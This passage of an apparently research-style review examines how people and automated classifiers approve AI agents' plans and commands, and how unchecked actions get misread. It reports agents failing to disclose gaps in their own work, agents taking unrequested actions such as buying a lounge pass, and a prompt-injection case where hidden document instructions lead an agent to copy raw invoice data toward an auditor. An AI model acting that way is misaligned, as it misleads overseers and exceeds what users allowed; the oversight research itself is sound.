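A company could save the list of 40 actions in the same way before the rehearsal. A missing result would then be visible, and the agent couldn't raise its coverage afterward by splitting the rehearsed actions into smaller ones. But ClaimReceipt cannot detect events outside the list or prove that a receipt's contents are true. Zhu and Chang tested it in a single simulated hotel market, where the same operator held all the signing keys. In real use, someone independent of the agent's operator should probably hold at least one key.

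### Carrying the status mark as data

After a check, its result still has to survive every summary on the way to the approver. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, so that the monitor can read it directly, but did not build or test such a system. For the deletion, the record might look like this:

```
action:    delete the old database
version:   3
check:     rehearsal on last night's copy
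status:    not checked
reason:    left out of the rehearsal
evidence:  none
```

An AI model could still write a summary of the plan, but only the checking software could change these fields. Every program that handled the plan would copy them unchanged, and the approval screen would read them directly. If the status were missing, the software would treat the action as "not checked". Terraform already does something similar in its machine-readable plans for the conditions it tests.

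This would protect the mark from a careless summary, but not from a weak original check, such as a rehearsal that compared only record counts.

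## Do people notice what a check left out?

A "not checked" mark that reaches the approval screen intact can still fail if the approver misreads it. On some screens, an unchecked action may have no mark, so the approver has to work out what the blank means. Researchers have studied how people interpret such gaps in news feeds, breast X-rays, repair diagrams and a guessing game. None of these experiments involved an agent's plan, but in each, people tended to treat what was missing as safer or less important than it was.

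### Headlines without a warning

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when only some false headlines carry warnings from fact-checkers. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the false headlines had the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time.

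On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average rating of 0.220 when no headlines carried warnings and 0.187 when they were tagged. But when other headlines were tagged, the average rating rose to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for untagged true ones. These increases are tiny, though the unwanted effect was about a third as large as the intended one. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect, because people seem to take a missing warning as a sign that the headline has passed a check.

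The second experiment asked 1,568 people who share political content online which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the warning was the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Stamps in use | Would share an unstamped false headline | Thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines |
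|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | Not asked |
| FALSE only | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| FALSE and TRUE | 26.9% | 16.0% |

Adding the "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect. The beliefs in the last column are probably more relevant to approvals, because people share headlines for many reasons besides accuracy. The "FALSE only" group was told in the instructions that an unstamped headline could be either unchecked or true, yet well over a third of the group concluded that fact-checkers had verified such headlines. Using both stamps reduced that share to 16.0%.

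Warnings can also do more harm than good if they cover too few false headlines. In the second experiment, a "FALSE" stamp reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, but seeing stamps on other headlines raised willingness to share an unstamped false headline by 6.4 points. Fact-checkers would therefore have to stamp more than 6.4/(13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%, of false headlines to lower the average willingness to share them. Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third, but they note that the effect may be weaker if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

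### Why the mistake can be reasonable

Even careful readers can show the implied truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues use a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that a perfectly rational person would also trust unmarked headlines more.

In a simple version of the argument, fact-checkers examine a share q of all headlines, true and false alike, and judge each one wrongly with probability e. They mark only the headlines they reject. A true headline then goes unmarked with probability 1 − qe, and a false one with probability 1 − q(1 − e). Seeing no warning multiplies the odds that a headline is true by

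(1 − qe) / (1 − q(1 − e)).

This ratio is greater than 1 if the fact-checkers examine at least some headlines and are right more often than wrong. If they also mark the headlines they accept, only unexamined headlines remain unmarked. A headline goes unexamined with probability 1 − q whether it is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and a missing mark is not evidence about its accuracy.

Suppose the approval screen for the database move flags only the actions that failed their rehearsal. The approver thinks any action has a 5% chance of being faulty and knows that the rehearsal covered 75% of the actions. If the rehearsal detects every fault, an action without a flag should be faulty with probability

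(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.25) ≈ 1.3%.

The deletion has no flag, so the approver becomes more comfortable with it. But the rehearsal left out the deletion, so its coverage was zero and its chance of being faulty is still 5%. The approver's mistake was to apply the plan's average coverage to this specific action, although the same arithmetic is correct for an action picked at random.

This error would probably matter more for plans than for headlines. Pennycook and colleagues chose at random which false headlines got a warning, so the untagged ones were no worse than the tagged ones. But in an agent's plan, the actions that are hard to rehearse are often the dangerous ones.

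### Labels on AI-generated images

Later researchers tested whether labels on AI-generated content have a similar effect, and most found a small one. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, ran a survey experiment in Germany with Instagram-style posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, and made unlabeled images seem more authentic by about a fifth of that amount. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with a total of 11,044 people, also found that unlabeled content seemed more authentic when other posts had labels. But Altay and Gilardi, who put AI labels on news headlines, did not find this effect.

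Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, suggest that images and text may affect people differently. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts, each with a claim and an image. Half the images were AI-generated, and half the claims in each group were true. This let them separate whether AI made the image from whether the claim is true, two questions that people easily confuse.

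The labels showed only whether an image was AI-generated, but participants also used them to judge whether the claim was true. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI-generated image 84.9% of the time if the image was labeled and 82.1% if it was not. But when labels were in use, participants were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

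People relied on the labels even when they had doubts about them. In one group, every AI-generated image had a label, yet 67.3% of participants said afterward that some labels had been missing, though the question may have suggested that answer. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people also relied on labels in a group where some really were wrong or missing.

An approver could similarly misread a "passed" mark. If the agent rehearses the deletion on a copy, the mark covers only the command, but an approver may think it means the deletion is safe. Marking every unchecked action wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the deletion would count as checked.

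A change in belief may not change a decision, either. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a text about a policy seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on support for it. An approver might likewise doubt an action more and still approve it.

Someone rating headlines in a survey has little at stake, while an approver may be responsible for a company's data. That might make approvers more careful, so it helps to look at professionals who make serious decisions with a computer's help.

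### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

In breast cancer screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Some use a computer aid that marks suspicious areas. It was designed to help them avoid overlooking something, not to indicate that an unmarked image is healthy.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how mammogram readers respond when the computer aid misses a cancer. They gave 20 British readers 60 cases, 30 with cancer. The aid had marked only the wrong places in 11 of the cancer cases and nothing in another nine.

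The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, far fewer than expected. The researchers could not tell whether the aid had misled the readers or the cases were just difficult, so they asked 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without the aid.

| What the aid did | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
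| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The difference was largest for the unmarked cancers. Readers with the aid correctly recalled the patient in 21% of their decisions, less than half the rate of readers without it.

The comparison has a serious weakness. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the aid may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, although neither difference was statistically significant. If general reluctance explains the nine-point gap for correctly marked cancers, and had the same effect on unmarked ones, it still leaves 16 of the 25 points unexplained. A lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain the rest, since 12 of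 the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers re-examined the cases knowing where each cancer was, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their assessments that six cancers were probably undetectable. Excluding these raised the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with the aid and 54% without it, leaving a gap of 21 points.

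The mix of cases was unusual too. Half of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the aid missed two-thirds of the cancers. All 20 readers in the first study had used the aid in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third. In each set of cases in that trial, at most a quarter of the images that the aid left unmarked came from women with cancer. In the new set, a third did (9 of 27), and the researchers had deliberately not warned the readers.

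Few readers seem to have noticed that the aid was less sensitive than before. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterward, and four of them thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones, apparently mistaking the less sensitive aid for a better one. An approver who has seen many complete previews of routine plans could make the same mistake with a short, clean preview of an unusual plan, which may be short because the tool could examine very little.

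Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the missing marks could have misled readers. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something odd and then dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. The readers had been told to examine each mammogram before looking at the aid's output, which would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Did the aid also mislead the best readers?

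The earlier trial is a fairer comparison because each of its 50 readers examined the same 180 cases both with and without the aid, in random order. On average, the aid made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* to see whether the aid had helped some readers and hindered others.

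They measured skill and difficulty from readings made without the aid. A reader's skill was the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. They then estimated how the aid changed the chance of a correct decision for each combination of skill and difficulty.

For the 44 less skilled readers, the aid raised the chance of recalling one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered the chance of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points. The aid had missed most of the harder cancers, so the most skilled readers seem to have lost some of their advantage on the cancers that most depended on their skill.

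Povyakalo and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They used the same data to decide where to divide the readers and the cancers into groups. The larger effect is based on only six people, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that its most experienced approvers will notice what a preview leaves out. It also shouldn't judge a preview tool only by its average effect, because better detection of easy errors could conceal worse detection of difficult ones.

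The mammogram studies probably resemble plan approval more than the headline experiments do. In both cases, a professional makes a serious decision using an imperfect check, which may have missed the most important problem. But someone reading a mammogram can often see a cancer without the aid, whereas an approver may be unable to tell from a list of actions whether the new database will be complete. Approvers may therefore depend even more on the check.

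The aid was also old-fashioned. In an earlier evaluation, it averaged about two marks per case, which meant that many were false alarms and that seeing no marks was unusual enough to be somewhat reassuring. A modern aid with fewer misses would give people better reasons to trust an unmarked image, but fewer chances to learn that such trust can be wrong.

### Missing branches in a repair diagram

Even someone who knows that a list is incomplete has to judge how much the missing part matters. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), using a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had main branches for the major causes and one for all other problems.

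In one test, the researchers asked mechanics to imagine 100 cars that would not start and to estimate how many of the failures belonged to each branch of a diagram. Some mechanics saw the full diagram. Others saw a version missing three major branches, so they should have assigned all the failures from those branches to "other problems". The estimate for "other problems" rose by only half as much as it should have.

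Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the mechanics with the full diagram assigned 40 of the 100 failures to the three branches. Those with the shorter version should then have added 40 to "other problems", but they would have added only about 20. The estimates had to total 100, so the other 20 would have gone to the causes still shown. The missing causes would therefore have seemed less common and the visible ones more common.

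Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people have more trouble thinking of causes they aren't shown. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs, so someone might count a failure from a missing branch under a visible one. The third is credibility, meaning that people may assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and in a separate task they observed which causes people could think of for themselves.

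Each explanation probably applies to the database move. Suppose the screen describes the 30 rehearsed actions in detail and groups the rest under "remaining steps". The approver may not think of the emails (availability). They may assume that "move customer records" includes deleting the old ones (ambiguity). Or they may trust the agent to have listed every dangerous action separately (credibility).

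The approver could then badly underrate the risk of the "remaining steps" if they judged it by the amount of text on the screen. These steps are only a quarter of the 40 actions, but they hold about 81% of the total weight under the first set of harm weights used earlier for this plan.

The fault-tree result is most relevant to plans whose unchecked part has a vague heading or none. An approver who sees "10 actions not rehearsed" on a screen has more information than the mechanics had with the shorter diagram. Without a list of the ten, though, the approver would have to imagine what they are and could underrate them for the same reasons.

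### When the other side chooses what to reveal

Economists have studied a related problem in which the person who holds the information decides whether to share it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran laboratory experiments with a simple game to test how people respond when that person stays silent.

One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can report it truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher guess. Both players know these rules.

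In theory, a skeptical receiver should treat silence as a sign that the sender has the lowest number. If all senders stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by reporting, so silence would mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Senders with a 3 would then gain by reporting too, so silence would mean 1 or 2. Senders with a 2 would then also report, and only those with a 1 would have no reason to.

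In practice, senders tended to report high numbers and withhold low ones, but many receivers weren't skeptical enough. When a sender reported nothing, receivers guessed too high on average, so senders with low numbers gained by withholding them. Receivers became more skeptical when they learned the actual number after every round.

Unlike these senders, an agent may omit something without any interest in hiding it. The omission can still be selective, because an agent reports only the rehearsals it was able to run. An approver who treats the omission as neutral makes much the same mistake as the receivers did, even if the agent is honest. Agents can also fail to mention gaps in their own work, as they did in the OverclaimBench tests.

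Feedback would also be much harder to provide for approvals. In the game, players got it after every round, but an approver may learn that an unchecked action was dangerous only when something goes badly wrong. If one in 100 unchecked deletions loses data, an approver who allows 50 unchecked deletions has about a 60% chance of never seeing a loss. Most such approvers would conclude that ignoring the gap is safe. A company could give them better feedback by showing them old plans and then revealing what the checks had missed, including errors that someone caught in time.

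### Telling the errors apart

An approver can misjudge a gap in a check by not seeing it, reading it as a pass, or seeing it but underrating its importance. Any of these errors can lead to the approval of a dangerous plan, so the approval alone doesn't show which one occurred. A company could tell them apart by asking the approver a few questions after they have read the screen but before anything runs.

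| Error | Question that would reveal it | A wrong answer in the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing the gap | Which actions did the rehearsal leave out? | "None that I noticed." |
| Reading the gap as a pass | What happened when the agent rehearsed the deletion? | "It worked." |
| Underrating the gap | What could go wrong with the deletion, and how likely is that? | "Nothing serious, since everything else passed." |

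The order of the questions matters because the second mentions the deletion and could alert an approver who had overlooked it. Including an action that did pass also helps, because otherwise "nobody rehearsed it" would always be the right answer.

Existing experiments separate the errors only partly. Pennycook and colleagues asked people what they thought an unmarked headline meant, and the answers are good evidence that many assumed it had passed a check. Readers in the mammogram studies also marked the features they found suspicious, but the published comparisons use only their final recall decisions. A reader who missed an unmarked cancer may never have looked at the right spot, or may have looked at it and been reassured by the missing mark. In the fault-tree study, the mechanics may have underrated the missing causes because they did not think of them.

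A remedy for one of these errors may do nothing for another. A "not checked" mark beside the deletion should stop most approvers from reading the blank as a pass, but it won't help someone who never scrolls down to it, and it won't show those who do see it how much the company could lose. An approver who answers all three questions correctly and still approves the plan has knowingly accepted the risk, which may be reasonable if the company has a tested backup.

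## How carefully do people review an agent's plans and actions?

An approver who sees and understands a "not checked" mark may still click "approve" out of habit. Since 2025, researchers have directly tested how people review agents' plans and actions. In most of these studies, people let through many harmful actions or flawed plans, often confidently, although showing them better evidence helped somewhat.

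### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they had to approve or refuse requests to run commands in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

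Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's figures:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

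Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read least. If the agent in the database example requested permission for each of its 40 actions, the approver would reach the deletion only after clicking through 39 other requests.

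The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A person responsible for a company's customer records would probably refuse more often. But people also tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often approvers catch dangerous commands at work. The drop during long sessions is probably more informative, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

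The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomized, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

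### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company presents this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which is probably true, but the difference in rates doesn't prove it.

A 3% rejection rate could be about right if nearly all the commands are safe. Commands are also hard to judge from the text of a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of damage to files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompts were uninformative.

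The 3% also excludes requests that users no longer see. In Claude Code, 62% of users have either used the setting that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Rejecting a plan is often just a way to request a change. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied how 16 developers reviewed plans from two similar agents, Claude Code and Codex. In the agents' ordinary plan modes, the developers made 54 comments or requests. Only 13 concerned what the software should do or how to test it, while 12 were about the plan's presentation, 11 asked for clarification, and seven limited how the agent could write the code. One developer using Waypoint, a tool for commenting on plans, wanted deleted bookmarks to remain recoverable for 30 days. This request was about what to build and didn't correct an error that only a careful reader would find.

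Revisions can inflate the rejection rate too. If every user rejected the first version of a plan and accepted the second, the rejection rate would be 50%, even though every task went ahead. The rate also varies between tools. Felder and colleagues cite another coding system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated.

A permission request also gives people fewer ways to object. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, someone who dislikes the agent's approach has little reason to refuse a harmless command.

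Even plans don't always get a careful reading. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or inspect the result later. That reasoning doesn't apply to the emails or the deletion in the database plan.

### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

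*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can recognize a flawed plan. In a simulation, 248 participants used an assistant agent for six everyday tasks. The researchers divided the participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions during execution. The initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

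| Task | Initial plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly, by group | Correct outcomes when nobody could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarm | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

Participants trusted most of the plans, so they were usually right about the good ones and wrong about the flawed ones. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed one of them. The plan covered everything the user had requested, and only someone who knew how the agent would carry it out could see the flaw.

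The problem is somewhat smaller than the low scores make it look. The credit card task had a flawed plan but still ended correctly 78% of the time without human help, so trusting that plan was not as unreasonable as the table suggests. The trip to Japan had a correct plan, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which even a perfect review of the plan wouldn't have caught.

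Letting people edit the plans slightly improved the currency plan but made the three good plans worse on average. Among participants who couldn't correct the agent's actions, the success rate for the alarm fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Current agents would make fewer mistakes on such simple tasks, but the mistakes in their longer plans may be harder to spot.

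### More trust without better judgment

Sending a plan back for revision could make the approver trust the next version more, whether or not it is better. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of this in a study of 30 people. Participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. In one version of the test, participants chose a line of the plan, and the model rewrote everything from there.

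Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale after these revisions, compared with 3.85 for the same model without them. But participants judged an average of 1.38 out of two plans correctly, compared with 1.52 without revisions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence. One possible reason is that people assumed the model would correct itself when it got another chance.

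Explanations raised the number of correct judgments from 1.52 to 1.76, a significant increase. However, the researchers wrote these explanations and used them to tell participants whether each plan was correct before they judged it. Participants still got about 12% of these decisions wrong, which is more surprising than the improvement. An agent's explanation of its own plan would be much less reliable.

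Waypoint had a similar effect on confidence. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a plan they had reviewed in Waypoint than one they had reviewed in an ordinary plan mode (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), but their scores on a short comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly between the two. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average in Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan mode.

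Some of the extra confidence may have been justified. When agents carried out the plans, they followed 31 of the 33 requests that developers had added through Waypoint and that could be assessed, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. An approver may not need to understand the whole system if the plan records what the agent must do and someone checks that the agent did it.

### What better evidence changes

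An approver can also miss a problem because the screen doesn't show the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request seems wrong.

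They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
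| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. People who expect half of all requests to be harmful are probably more suspicious than approvers who rarely see a harmful one.

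*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a different way to present evidence to people checking a web agent's answer after the agent has finished. The system picks out the pages the agent relied on, restores the agent's filters and searches, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake and correct it on the same page.

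In a study of 14 people, each participant checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the answers and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other half. Both interfaces included a log of the agent's steps.

| | With HANSEL | With the ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, for tasks completed correctly | 130 s | 168 s |
| Correct final answers | 82.1% | 75.0% |
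| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the overall difference in accuracy was not. HANSEL made checking faster, but it may have raised confidence more than accuracy. Some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps without examining whether those steps were right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also tested a new way to present an agent's record. It helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence, according to Hossain and colleagues' summary.

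HANSEL can at least reveal when an answer has no supporting pages, as happened when an agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from its own knowledge. An empty evidence panel is hard to mistake for a successful check, though the user study didn't test this.

A successful check can mislead reviewers more than a panel that shows no checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error. Participants readily noticed errors that made a test fail, but they often missed errors that the available tests didn't catch, and remained highly confident. Many had run only generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem.

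### Automated approval or fewer human decisions?

This evidence could mean that automated checks should take over routine approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and fatigue didn't affect it. Since August 14, 2026, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans.

But as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. It also judges actions one at a time, so it may not be able to tell whether the new database is complete enough for the old one to be deleted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include this deletion.

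The other reading is that people review badly because they get too many poorly presented requests, so they should make fewer decisions with better evidence. The results from Hossain and colleagues support giving people better evidence, but it is less certain that they should make fewer decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

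| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| An AI model first, then the participant for the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The participant's own standing rules, with prompts where a rule required them | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to stricter review. The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who still approved nearly half of them. Participants who wrote standing rules set 81% of them to "ask", then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and some participants may have approved an unrequested action because they wanted what it offered, such as a lounge pass.

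The two approaches can work together. Automated checks could handle the 34 reversible actions in the database plan, while a person decides on the emails and the deletion. But the person would need better evidence than an ordinary permission prompt provides. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that got past the classifier, so showing people the difficult cases in the same format may not help much.

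Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division. For one agent, their automated gate reduced runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 out of 120. However, when the gate could see only part of what the agent had done, blocking every uncertain action lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. They suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, along with a clear statement of what evidence is missing, but they haven't tested how people would respond.

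No study found so far varies how much of a plan has been verified and measures whether people approve it. Hossain and colleagues varied the evidence that reviewers saw, not the share of the plan that had been checked. *VeriPlan* (2025) compared versions of a planning tool with different verification features, but measured performance, usefulness and satisfaction rather than approval. It is therefore unknown whether approvers would be more cautious about a plan with 30 of 40 actions checked than one with 39 of 40, or whether they would care more about which actions were unchecked than about how many.

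## How do other fields record what was not checked?

Software suppliers, safety engineers and auditors also have to hand over work that nobody has fully checked, and their fields have standard ways to record what was not checked. These conventions differ in whether they identify the gap, explain the reason for it and adjust the overall verdict to reflect it.

### Lists of software components

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Most components rely on other components, called dependencies. When someone discovers a security flaw in a component, a company can search its lists for the programs that contain it. If a program's list doesn't include the component, the program may not contain it, or whoever wrote the list may never have looked for it.

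In 2021, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *The Minimum Elements*, which required anyone listing a program's components to identify "known unknowns" by distinguishing components with no further dependencies from those whose dependencies they didn't know. Readers were supposed to assume that the data was incomplete unless the list's author stated otherwise.

On July 29, 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from other countries replaced these rules with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new document drops the phrase "known unknowns", which organizations had found ambiguous. If required information is missing, an SBOM's author should now state whether it is unknown or withheld. Readers may treat the SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

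This distinction helps the reader decide what to do next. A supplier can release withheld information on request, but someone has to investigate to find information that is unknown. In the database example, the approval request might omit a customer's email address for privacy, or because the agent hasn't determined it yet.

The 2026 version also nearly reverses the 2021 default on what a recipient may conclude when a component isn't listed. It asks authors to list every component at every depth, so that a recipient can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component doesn't affect them. CISA leaves checking the lists' completeness outside the minimum elements, but suggests using other sources, such as tools that analyze the finished program, to find unlisted components.

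CycloneDX, one of the two main formats for these lists, lets authors state how complete a list is. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) gives five main values for this, and code documentation on MetaCPAN includes a sixth, "not specified".

| Value | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Complete | The list includes everything |
| Incomplete | Something is missing |
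| Incomplete, first-party only | The list includes only the author's own components |
| Incomplete, third-party only | The list includes only other people's components |
| Unknown | The author usually tried to list everything but can't tell whether anything is missing |
| Not specified | The author makes no statement about completeness |

The middle two values are easy to misread. "Incomplete, third-party only" means that the list includes only third-party components, but it sounds as if the missing components are all third-party. The label "incomplete, reversible actions only" on an approval screen would cause the same confusion.

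CycloneDX's *Component Compositions* gives the example of a program with three libraries. The program's author marks the list of components and the links between them as complete. The reader has to take the author's word for this, because the standard has no way to enforce accuracy or completeness.

### A statement that almost nobody makes

*No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) examined 78,612 component lists from public code. Only 59 of the 61,691 CycloneDX lists (0.10%) recorded how complete they were, and 54 of those included the value "unknown".

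Many lists also lacked the links that show which components depend on which. Of the lists that software could read, 52.9% omitted the dependency field, although NTIA had required it. Excluding one automated project that accounted for nearly half of the collection, the share was still 42.3%. Another 8.8% of lists had the field but left most components unconnected. In 4,855 cases, the field contained no usable links. Such a field might satisfy a compliance check but wouldn't help a reader.

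Some software uses these links to decide which security flaws to fix first. If no chain of links leads from the program to a flawed component, the software may treat the component as unreachable and multiply the flaw's risk score by zero. In doing so, it makes the same closed-world assumption that would let a household robot put a metal pot in the microwave.

Zięba-Kozarzewski calculated that this rule would remove 96.4% of the components from a typical list with too few links to be informative. Across the collection, the components it would remove contained 29 different flaws that attackers had exploited, and these flaws appeared in 1,901 lists.

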